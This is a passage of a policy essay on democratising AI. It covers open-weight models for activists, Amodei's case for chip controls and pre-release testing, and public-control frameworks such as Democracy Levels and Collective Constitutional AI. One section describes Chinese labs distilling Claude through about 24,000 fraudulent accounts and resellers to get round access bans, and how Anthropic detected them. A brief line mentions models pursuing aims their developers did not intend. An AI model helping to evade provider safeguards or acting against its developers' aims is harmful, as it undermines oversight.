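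Human rights groups focus more on individual citizens. In October, Giandana Gigena (2026) used concrete initiatives to argue in *Openness in AI development*, an article for the digital-rights group Access Now, that openness can increase people's agency over AI. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation made a more absolute claim in a November essay for the Journal of Democracy, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. He imagined a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy or disloyal employee can steal them. A model on her own laptop sends nothing out. Closed models also usually require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people, especially under authoritarian rule. According to the Human Rights Foundation, OpenAI added a further barrier in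 2025 when it began requiring a government-issued ID from users who wanted its latest models through its programming interface.

Authoritarian governments can download the same weights, and they have far more computers than a protest group. Gladstein's best answer is that such governments already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so withholding open models would mostly take tools away from activists. That is convincing for research, drafting and translation, but weaker for capabilities that a government doesn't yet have, because a release would give it those too.

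### What each kind of user controls

The stronger claim depends on what a person can do with a copy of the weights. Many people who use open models do not run them at home, so rented machines need their own column.

| | Hosted closed model | Open weights on rented machines | Open weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read requests | The developer, and governments that can compel it | The operator, unless encryption prevents it | Nobody else, if the machine is secure |
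| Who can end access | The developer, or a government with authority over it | The operator, but the user can take the same model elsewhere | Nobody at a distance |
| What sets the price | The developer's decision | Competition between operators | Hardware and electricity |
| Who can alter the model | The developer, with some settings for users | The user | The user |
| Who makes the next version | The developer | Usually the original developer | Usually the original developer |

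Someone who uses a hosted model controls what they ask and what they do with the answers. That is very useful to a person who needs a contract explained, but it gives them no protection against the provider. Someone who has the weights can also keep an old version, remove a refusal or build a product. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could not have switched off Anysphere's copy.

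Compute limits the second kind of control. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that Moonshot's new Kimi model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than 40 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte laptop. The dissident would have to rent machines to run it. Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open model released in August, does run on a personal computer, according to Fortune (2026), but models of that size do not match the frontier. Gladstein himself wrote that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need.

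A hosting service can offer privacy without a private data centre by using encryption to hide users' requests from its operator. The Human Rights Foundation says activists can already use open-weight models this way, through services such as Maple and Tinfoil. Users still rely on somebody else's hardware and on the technique working as promised. A private mode for a closed model, of the kind Zuckerberg proposed, could also protect requests, so the need for privacy doesn't by itself make open weights necessary. With open weights, though, a user who loses the encrypted service can run the same model elsewhere.

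People who have a model's weights can adapt it, but they also depend on its developer to release the next one, and developers change their minds. Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (2025) reported Zuckerberg saying in July 2025 that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". By August 2026 he was promising to resume open releases. Licences can restrict use as well. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* (2025) noted that the terms of Meta's Llama 4 treat organisations with more than 700 million users differently. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) makes the general point that access alone doesn't supply knowledge, trust in a model, or the ability to steer or replace it.

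A model's country of origin raises the same problem. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically would exchange one dependence for another. Dependence on China would be less severe, because Beijing cannot recall a model that a ministry has already downloaded, while Washington has shown that it can interrupt access to a hosted one. Still, a ministry that builds its services around Chinese models will want the next release, and it has no guarantee of getting one.

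### One provider at the centre

The most common criticism of Altman's version is that OpenAI can remain the central supplier while calling the result decentralised. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he never offered a range of competing providers as an alternative to concentration. He instead imagined users with access, which lets OpenAI present its own growth as a way of spreading power. His third principle goes further and justifies the company's enormous purchases of compute as a means to universal prosperity.

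Critics make the same objection about Zuckerberg. Digital Trends remarked that Meta's users would receive an assistant "built and governed somewhere else". PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in his August essay and none of "advertising", although advertising pays for the compute he describes. Users might reasonably wonder whose goals an agent will serve when a sponsor wants their attention. Scott (2026) extended the criticism to open weights in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, arguing that ownership stays concentrated when only some people have the hardware and skill to run the models and everyone else relies on hosted services.

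Wide use does not dilute political influence either. Forlini reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a political committee that supports President Trump. Free ChatGPT accounts do not give users comparable influence in Washington, however many people have them.

OpenAI's defenders can reasonably reply that most people benefit from things they don't own, and that insisting on ownership could leave them with nothing. Mozilla concedes that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use, while an open alternative takes time and expertise to assemble. Competition also gives users some power, because they can switch assistants, and cheap open models put pressure on everyone's prices. Three months after Altman's principles, OpenAI signed a text asking policymakers to keep "the frontier plural". But in November The Straits Times was still reporting that OpenAI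 executives had expressed scepticism about open-weight models.

In New Delhi, Lehane himself compared AI to electricity, and the comparison strengthens the reply. Electric power gave households a great deal of independence without their owning generators. But in many countries the law requires a utility to serve its customers, a regulator reviews its prices, and the company cannot disconnect a house because its strategy has changed. Neither Altman nor Zuckerberg has offered AI users such an enforceable right.

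## The case for restricting chips and testing models before release

Sharing AI widely does little to restrain a government that trains its own frontier model and keeps it secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers that the main danger. Amodei, its chief executive, wants democracies to stay ahead by denying advanced chips to authoritarian states and by stopping foreign laboratories from copying American models by training on their answers. He also wants qualified outsiders to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether its weights are open or closed.

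### Two dangers and three measures

In July 2026, as other companies signed the open letter defending open weights, some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on Chinese open models to protect its business. Amodei answered within days that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the compute to run them.

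He then distinguished two dangers. The greater is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds more powerful models than the United States has and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people more deeply than any government can today. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army, for drones, and to the security ministry, for surveillance.

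The lesser danger is that anyone could use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself could pursue aims its developers did not intend. Open weights matter more here because developers can hardly monitor their use or keep safeguards on them. But banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop the likely attackers, who don't run legitimate businesses.

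Amodei's first measure is to ban sales to China of powerful chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling. His argument relies on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably with more compute and training. China makes few advanced chips, so he argues that without American ones it cannot train better models than the United States can. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that he expected the critical period for AI to fall within those years. The controls would therefore delay China, and he is betting that the delay will last long enough.

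His second measure is a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which takes much less compute than training from scratch and so weakens the chip controls. The third is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei used biology to dispute the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, and said that tests should settle the question. Defending a population takes years even when everything goes well, he argued, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Zuckerberg also treats biology as a special case, but he would change strategy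 if harmful cases began to appear. That might be soon enough for a hosted model, but it would be too late for an open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies. This is the best reason for testing models before release.

The third measure would fail if American officials stopped a dangerous open model and a laboratory elsewhere published an equivalent, because anyone could download that one instead. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

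### Why not a balance of power between states?

Zuckerberg relies on a balance among many holders of AI to prevent domination. Amodei thinks a balance among states could still turn out badly. When ChinaTalk asked him how he could support export controls after years of warning against an AI race, he said the race would be worst if the United States and China were evenly matched, because each would have good reason to keep pushing and nothing would hold them back.

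Amodei gave another reason in the January essay. Even if several powers had strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. Someone who favours open weights could reply that the population should therefore have powerful AI too. Amodei answered in an August post on X that open models only partly solve the problem because people still need compute to run them, which is true, though activists already rent compute.

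### Distillation and the chip lead

Developers routinely train small, cheap models on the answers of their own large ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic objects when a competitor does this to Claude in secret and against Anthropic's terms. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

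Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, another replaced it. A single request, such as one for careful data analysis, could look innocent, so Anthropic looked for slight variations of the same request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which makes good training material. It also asked for harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions, and Anthropic thought this was probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored topics. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

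The accusation matters to the case for chip controls because Chinese progress had seemed to show that the controls were failing. Anthropic replied that much of this progress came from copying American models, and that copying on this scale also requires advanced chips, so a shortage of chips slows both copying and independent development. It added that the copies are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards.

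The evidence comes from Anthropic, including the technical traces it used to identify the laboratories. Anthropic counted the exchanges but did not estimate how much they improved anyone's model. DeepSeek, the best known of the three laboratories, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. Fortune (2026) also questioned where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins.

The explanation is also hard to disprove. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's cheaply trained model unsettled markets, Amodei read it as a sign that the controls were working, according to The Next Web. In May 2026, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" and attributed China's near-parity to talent, loopholes and distillation. Supporters can credit the controls if Chinese models lag and blame the leaks if they catch up. A fairer test would be whether the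 gap widens once American companies and officials have closed the leaks.

Amodei says that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. He thinks even a short lead may be decisive, because each generation of AI can help to design the next, and whoever gets ahead first might stay ahead permanently. Much of the case for chip controls depends on that belief. If AI improves like other technologies, a lead of a few months would be a small benefit for so strict a policy. People who doubt Amodei's view can still want the controls for other reasons, such as limiting how many copies of a model the Chinese army can run.

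### From the 2024 essay to mandatory tests

Amodei first set out his coalition in October 2024, three months after Altman's op-ed, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mostly about what could go right with AI, but in it he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace in the way he expected it to improve health. Better propaganda and surveillance might even help autocrats, he argued, so democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived.

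Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, even the worst adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing. In the best case, the result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. The physicist Max Tegmark described the strategy as gaining support in American and allied security, AI safety and technology circles.

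Amodei still wants democracies ahead in AI and China without advanced chips, but since that essay he has grown warier of the democracies themselves. In January 2026 he ranked democracies with strong AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors he feared. Armies and spy agencies normally need many people to cooperate, and some may refuse to act against fellow citizens. AI tools need very few operators, so a government could use them to get around that check, and he noted that other safeguards were already eroding in some democracies. He would allow AI for national defence except where it "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

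The Decoder reported that critics of that essay pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration enforcement agency track migrants. The contract is consistent with his wish to arm democracies. Whether his limits hold depends on how such customers use Claude, which outsiders can rarely see.

His views on regulation changed faster. In January he favoured "limited rules" until stronger evidence of danger appeared. On 10 June, after Anthropic had built its Mythos model, he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" (quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). He wanted qualified third parties to test models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. A government agency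 could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went further than President Trump's executive order.

In 2024, Amodei hoped that every dissident could carry a brilliant AI adviser on peaceful resistance that dictators could not block or censor. That hope fits badly with Anthropic's current policy. The company withholds Claude from China on national security grounds, so a dissident in Beijing would find it easier to get an open-weight model, probably a Chinese one.

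### How the position differs from the coalition view

OpenAI and Anthropic both want democracies to lead in AI, and Lehane's 2025 tiers also denied China advanced chips. The companies disagree about how much spreading American technology helps. Lehane counted each country that built on American systems as a gain. Amodei distrusts the idea that America wins by spreading its technology. When people used that idea to justify selling chips to China, he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

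He is less worried about other autocracies than about China. He wrote in January that governments without democratic institutions could seize large data centres on their territory and use the AI inside, but he considered this a smaller danger because such countries don't build frontier models themselves. He would thus worry about a Gulf monarchy in Lehane's top tier but wouldn't necessarily exclude it. He also doesn't oppose spreading AI among friendly countries, since Anthropic's May paper called for democracies to adopt it faster.

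The sharper disagreement is about release. Altman told lawmakers that the state should fund safety testing instead of requiring approval before release, according to The Next Web. If a test showed that a new model gave real help with a biological weapon, the agency in Amodei's proposal could stop the release. Under Altman's approach, the developer would see the result and presumably still decide whether to release the model, at least until Congress gave someone else that power.

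### Incumbents and gatekeepers

The most common complaint about Anthropic's programme is that it would benefit Anthropic. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) follows the argument through August. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", which means frightening the government into rules that only a rich company can easily meet. Sacks compared the proposed agency to the state offices that issue driving licences, and argued that models would wait in line for approval while Chinese developers carried on.

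Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the largest companies and help smaller ones. The June framework partly supports his claim. Quartz (2026) reported that it covers a model only if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and the developer either earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up with little revenue and a modest budget would be exempt even if it trained a very large model.

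But that exemption conflicts with his July demand for tests of every sufficiently capable model. He says distillation lets a laboratory reach high capability with much less compute. A small company could therefore produce a dangerous model while staying below the thresholds, and release its weights before anyone tested it. To resolve this, Anthropic would have to replace the measures of size with a measure of capability, which would bring some small developers back under the rules and revive part of Sacks's complaint.

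Kahn defended regulation by pointing out that San Francisco restaurants face more rules than AI companies do at the federal level, yet more than 3,000 of them still compete. The comparison shows that safety rules don't have to eliminate competition, but it is weaker evidence for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies can afford to develop.

Critics also fear that Anthropic and the government would together decide who gets powerful AI. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", although Sacks noted that Amodei had not directly denied it. The story is weak evidence without a recording or a named witness. Sacks made the better point when he wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas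 Sacks and his allies consider it too powerful to centralise.

Altman expressed a related fear that month, warning in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) that people alarmed by AI's dangers might trade away "a lot of liberty for safety" and leave control in few hands. SiliconANGLE took this as a reference to Amodei and added that Anthropic had "refused to endorse" open-weight models. The July statement is more favorable to such models than this suggests, though Anthropic had not released any of its own.

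Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and serving powerful models takes so much compute. He says this is very different from having only one or a few companies in the future, and he wants "rules of the road" that leave room for open weights. His proposal would also give final authority to a public agency, which could overrule Anthropic as well as its rivals. Anthropic has already been subject to such power, in the June order against its two newest models (Fortune, 2026). Companies would still largely choose the customers, countries and prices for the models that pass.

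### Gulf money

Some of Anthropic's shareholders are hard to reconcile with its warnings about autocracy. The company had earlier declined Saudi money, but in July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. "I really wish we weren't in this position," he wrote, as quoted by The American Bazaar, explaining that the company needed the capital to stay competitive. He added that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was a hard principle to run a business on.

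Gulf investment soon followed. In September 2025 Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Singapore's GIC and the American firm Coatue led the $30 billion round that Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was one of five co-leads. That round valued the company at $380 billion. EnterpriseAM's *MGX is in on Anthropic* reported that MGX also invested in the next round, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, so the shares it had bought in February had more than doubled in value on paper.

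Amodei's case against arming autocracies concerns chips and models, and a minority shareholder receives neither. His demand that China go without chips was as strict in 2026 as before the Gulf funds invested in Anthropic. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* was therefore too simple in treating the decision to accept their investment as proof that the company was abandoning its principles for money. Still, by his own account Anthropic is making authoritarian rulers richer, and a company that raises tens of billions of dollars every few months has a reason to keep its largest investors content. No public evidence shows that these investors have changed a policy.

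Outsiders would find it difficult to tell. Anthropic did not state how much Gulf investors owned in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for a stock market listing, because none held the 5% that would require disclosure, EnterpriseAM reported. MGX has also backed OpenAI and xAI, so its fortunes don't depend on Anthropic alone. It also wants chips of its own, and in July the US Commerce Department said it intended to look favourably on MGX's applications for licences to buy them.

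## The case for public control over decisions about AI

Under Amodei's proposal, a public agency could block a dangerous model, but most of the people affected would have no part in the decision. Advocates of public control want those people to have a say. They consider AI democratic to the extent that the people it affects can shape or overrule decisions about it, regardless of who builds it or how many people use it. According to an essay in New Global Politics, access alone only partly realises democratic ideals, because democracy also needs a fair and equal way of deciding matters of public concern.

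Seger and colleagues call this the democratisation of governance. Altman promised a form of it in April 2026 without naming any procedure. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what such a promise could involve. It defines a democratic process as one that gives participants a kind of equality at an essential stage of a collective decision. Elections and citizens' assemblies drawn by lot both qualify.

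Ovadya and colleagues offer three reasons for using democratic processes. First, public deliberation can give legitimacy to power that a company would otherwise hold without it. Second, giving people an equal say respects their equal moral standing and protects them from domination. Third, a large group can know things that a small one misses.

They don't want a vote on everything. They think the moral case for public control is stronger when a decision affects third parties who cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. Setting the safety threshold that a model must meet before release could qualify. A sharp change to a chatbot that many people depend on emotionally or for their income could also qualify, but one user's choice of a friendlier tone would not.

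### Six levels of authority

Ovadya and colleagues modelled their Democracy Levels framework on the standard scale for self-driving cars, in which control moves step by step from the driver to the machine. In the framework, control moves from an organisation that can decide alone, such as an AI company or a regulator, to a democratic process. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI may be used to persuade people.

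| Level | What the public process does | Who has the last word | Example: rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Gives advice when the company asks, on a question the company chose | The company, which interprets the advice | The public recommends, and the company writes the rules |
| L2 | Produces a decision that is ready to implement | The public by default, though the company may amend or veto through a procedure or criteria it fixed beforehand | The public's rules take effect unless the company uses that procedure |
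| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The public, within the question set and the limits of law and technology | The public's rules take effect as written |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition occurs, and binds the company | The public, whether or not the company wanted to ask | Plans to deploy a new model trigger a fresh decision on the rules |
| L5 | Decides when and how public processes will run | Several bodies that check one another | Those bodies decide when the rules need revising, and by what method |

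At L2 the company can still refuse, but only on grounds it set before it knew what the public would want. At L3 it loses the veto, but it can still avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking the question. L4 removes that power too. An organisation can apply different levels to different decisions, for instance L2 to releases and L4 to the written rules for its model's behaviour. It can also bind itself for a limited period, such as two years.

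The level shows how much power a process has, and a separate set of 13 criteria helps to judge whether it should have that power. Six concern the quality of the process. They cover whether participants represent the population, have the relevant information and deliberate properly, whether their decision is specific enough to carry out, and whether the process can withstand manipulation and be followed by outsiders. Three concern the organisation giving up power, which must build the process into its work, commit to the result and have the legal and technical means to bind itself. The last four cover whether the public knows about the process, will take part and accepts it as legitimate, and whether watchdogs can hold everyone to their promises.

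An evaluator records the answers on a "Democratic System Card" and then judges the highest level at which the process could be trusted in that setting. The card has no numerical scale and no rule for weighing the criteria against each other, so two evaluators could disagree. A company grading itself also has a reason to be generous. The card is mainly useful for showing critics the grounds for a judgement.

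Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the scale with a poor process, because the organisation could then bind itself to a badly made decision. A companion questionnaire helps organisations choose a target level. Reasons to aim higher include significant effects on the public, while the need for an emergency response is a reason to aim lower.

Meta's Oversight Board shows why evaluators need to measure both how binding a body's decisions are and how well it represents the public. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, so Ovadya and colleagues place those rulings at L4. The Board's wider policy advice doesn't bind Meta and belongs at L1. But the Board was not designed to represent the public, and its rulings limit Meta's power without giving that power to users.

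### What 1,002 Americans wanted from a chatbot

In the best-documented experiment with an AI model, conducted in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked a sample of Americans to write the principles for training one. The experiment used Anthropic's existing method, Constitutional AI, but replaced the developers' list of principles, the "constitution", with one written by the participants. In this method, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and those comparisons steer its training.

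For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. The study excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilots without this filter had produced poor data, even after the researchers tried to explain the subject.

Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, a third of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to cast up to 30 votes before adding a statement. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution could not satisfy,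 such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

To choose among these, the researchers used a score that penalises statements opposed by any sizeable bloc. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. For each statement *s*, the score multiplied the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

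GAC stands for "group-aware consensus". If everyone in a large group and half of a small group agreed with a statement, it would score 0.5, even though most people supported it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, it would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set that cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's document. This made the two models easier to compare, but it also meant that Anthropic's document determined how long the public's list would be.

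The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The lists shared about half their concepts. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions across the spectrum, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. It was more forthcoming on factual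 controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

These results show that lay people can supply the principles for a working model without making it obviously less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not established how far such models follow a given principle. The new constitution caused the drop in bias, since nothing else differed, but a company could have written an equally impartial list without consulting anyone. The public's list also gave no guidance for cases where two principles conflict, which chatbots face constantly.

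### Why the experiment ranks so low

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI "arguably" at L1. The participants' input informed the training of a research model, and Anthropic used one clause from their list to train a model that it released. But Anthropic had not promised to use any of it. L2 would have required the company to set rules in advance for merging, rewording, accepting or rejecting the public's statements. L3 would also have required it to commit to adopting the result. The participants could have cast the same votes at all three levels, which differ in what the company must do with those votes.

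A binding version would still have needed a better process. Voting alone on short statements involves little deliberation, and participants didn't have to consider how one principle might undermine another. The sample scores reasonably well on representation, but the process would do much worse on the card's questions about information and deliberation.

Meta's Community Forums, which grew out of the pilots in public deliberation that Seger and colleagues described, were an attempt at better deliberation. Meta intended them to be representative, and the forums on AI informed its policies and product decisions. Ovadya and colleagues also place these forums at L1 because Meta kept the final say. It can be hard to credit a product change to participants, because the company may have planned it already or may combine their advice with other considerations.

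OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded outside teams to develop ways of consulting the public, which gives people even less power than consulting them does. The grants could improve the methods available to a company, but they did not oblige OpenAI to put any particular decision about ChatGPT to the public. Google DeepMind's STELA project belongs to the same early wave. Ovadya and colleagues defend these imperfect efforts as a way for companies to learn how to run such processes. That defence is reasonable for a first attempt, but less so if companies keep consulting the public without giving it more power over decisions.

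These experiments took place before 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) again listed "Democratization" first among the principles behind its public policy. By then, the sharpest disputes over public consent were about the data centers that house its models.

### Data centres and the power to refuse

On 5 November 2026, two days after midterm elections in which American voters turned against data centres, OpenAI published a National Community Compact for the sites it plans to build. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* promised host communities a "clear say". The company said it had been working on the announcement for months (Bass, 2026, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*).

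Each of OpenAI's new data centers will have its own "local compact", a published list of commitments that reflects local priorities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (2026) reports that residents will give their views while plans can still change, have a named contact for as long as the site operates, and receive annual public reports. OpenAI has promised to pay for its electricity and the grid upgrades it requires, to give financial guarantees in case it abandons a project, and to stop asking public officials for non-disclosure agreements, except for narrow protections for matters such as security and trade secrets.

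Residents have already influenced some benefits. In Effingham County, Georgia, OpenAI says residents helped shape a $4.8 million grant for free school meals for all 14,000 pupils. Families in Pike County, Ohio, made childcare a priority, and OpenAI and its partner SB Energy committed $6 million to it. OpenAI has also promised to work with residents and local officials on an Ohio Community Compact.

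None of these commitments gives a community the power to refuse a data centre. OpenAI decides whether to propose a site, what to ask and how to use the answers, which places the compact at L1. The timing of disclosure may weaken it further. Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* reports that the company will publish construction plans and noise projections before construction starts, while InfoCom and The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* say it will do so before operations start. If the later date is correct, residents would have little chance to change the building because it would already be built.

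The compact also covers only future sites that OpenAI both owns and operates, so it appears to exclude the data centre in Saline, Michigan, which Related Digital is developing for Oracle and OpenAI. Residents there have complained about the electricity grid and water supply, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills* (2026). In July, opponents of the project held a "Honk For Democracy" protest, pictured in Sataua (2026), *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*.

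OpenAI treats voluntary promises as only a starting point. In a separate policy blueprint, it asked governments to limit non-disclosure agreements, require public reporting and make large electricity users pay the costs they add to the grid, as Shapero reported in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*. Such laws would give residents better information and protect them from higher electricity bills, but they would not give a town the right to refuse a data center.

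Voters used their existing powers to limit development. InfoCom, citing Ballotpedia and CNBC, reports that they backed restrictions or rejected pro-development proposals in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states. Engadget's *OpenAI says it will protect local resources* reports 39 successful measures, counting only restrictions. Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who wants an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Before the vote, local opposition had already disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch cited by Bass. Lehane told Bass that OpenAI had to listen, adding, "This is how democracy is supposed to work."

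A local vote can be stronger than anything in the compact, because the company cannot ignore a legal ban. But it covers only a small part of AI's effects on people. A county that keeps out a data centre gains no influence over the model, which will run somewhere else. Most of the people who would benefit from cheaper AI live outside the county and have no vote there. Local control works best for local harms such as noise, water use and higher bills.

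### Himmelreich's objection

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He first objects that this demand rests on weak grounds because it doesn't respond to a real need for legitimation. Governments must justify themselves to the public because they can force people to obey, but a firm that chooses how to train a spam filter has no comparable power.

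Himmelreich also argues that wider participation would duplicate the work of legislatures, courts and agencies, which can already govern AI. He says it would use resources in ways that create new injustices, and could be morally short-sighted because the public can overlook serious wrongs. He also argues that it would be the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. He would rather make the officials and agencies that already make collective decisions more democratic.

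In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible at first but, they claim, rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratisation may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing it too soon.

Ovadya and colleagues answer the claim of duplication more specifically. They argue that AI companies are closer to the relevant facts and can act faster than regulators, that some governments are themselves undemocratic, and that models are used across borders while a parliament represents only one country. Foreign users who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, for example, had no vote on the American order, and better American agencies would not have given them one.

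Himmelreich's first objection works against a general demand for participation, but it is much weaker against participation in the few decisions that meet the conditions set by Ovadya and colleagues. The default behaviour of a chatbot that millions of people consult about politics affects even those who never use it. His worry about cost is less serious when organisers draw a few hundred people by lot than when they expect everyone to attend meetings. His point about moral short-sightedness still holds, because a perfectly representative panel can make unjust decisions. Courts and constitutional rights exist partly for that reason, and a company that agreed to be bound by a panel at L3 would need some equivalent.

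### Expertise, speed and the choice of public

Few citizens can tell whether a test for biological weapons risk is well designed, but advocates of public control argue that citizens can decide how much risk to accept, and for what benefits, and leave the design to specialists. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes one way to combine public will with expert knowledge. An essay from the German organisation Publix argues that companies often present choices about values as purely technical, so the public never learns there was a choice. This division of labour is sound, but the specialists who frame the options influence the answer. If they all work for the AI company, a citizens' panel may just approve its plans. The system card therefore includes a question about whether information also came from independent experts and the people most affected.

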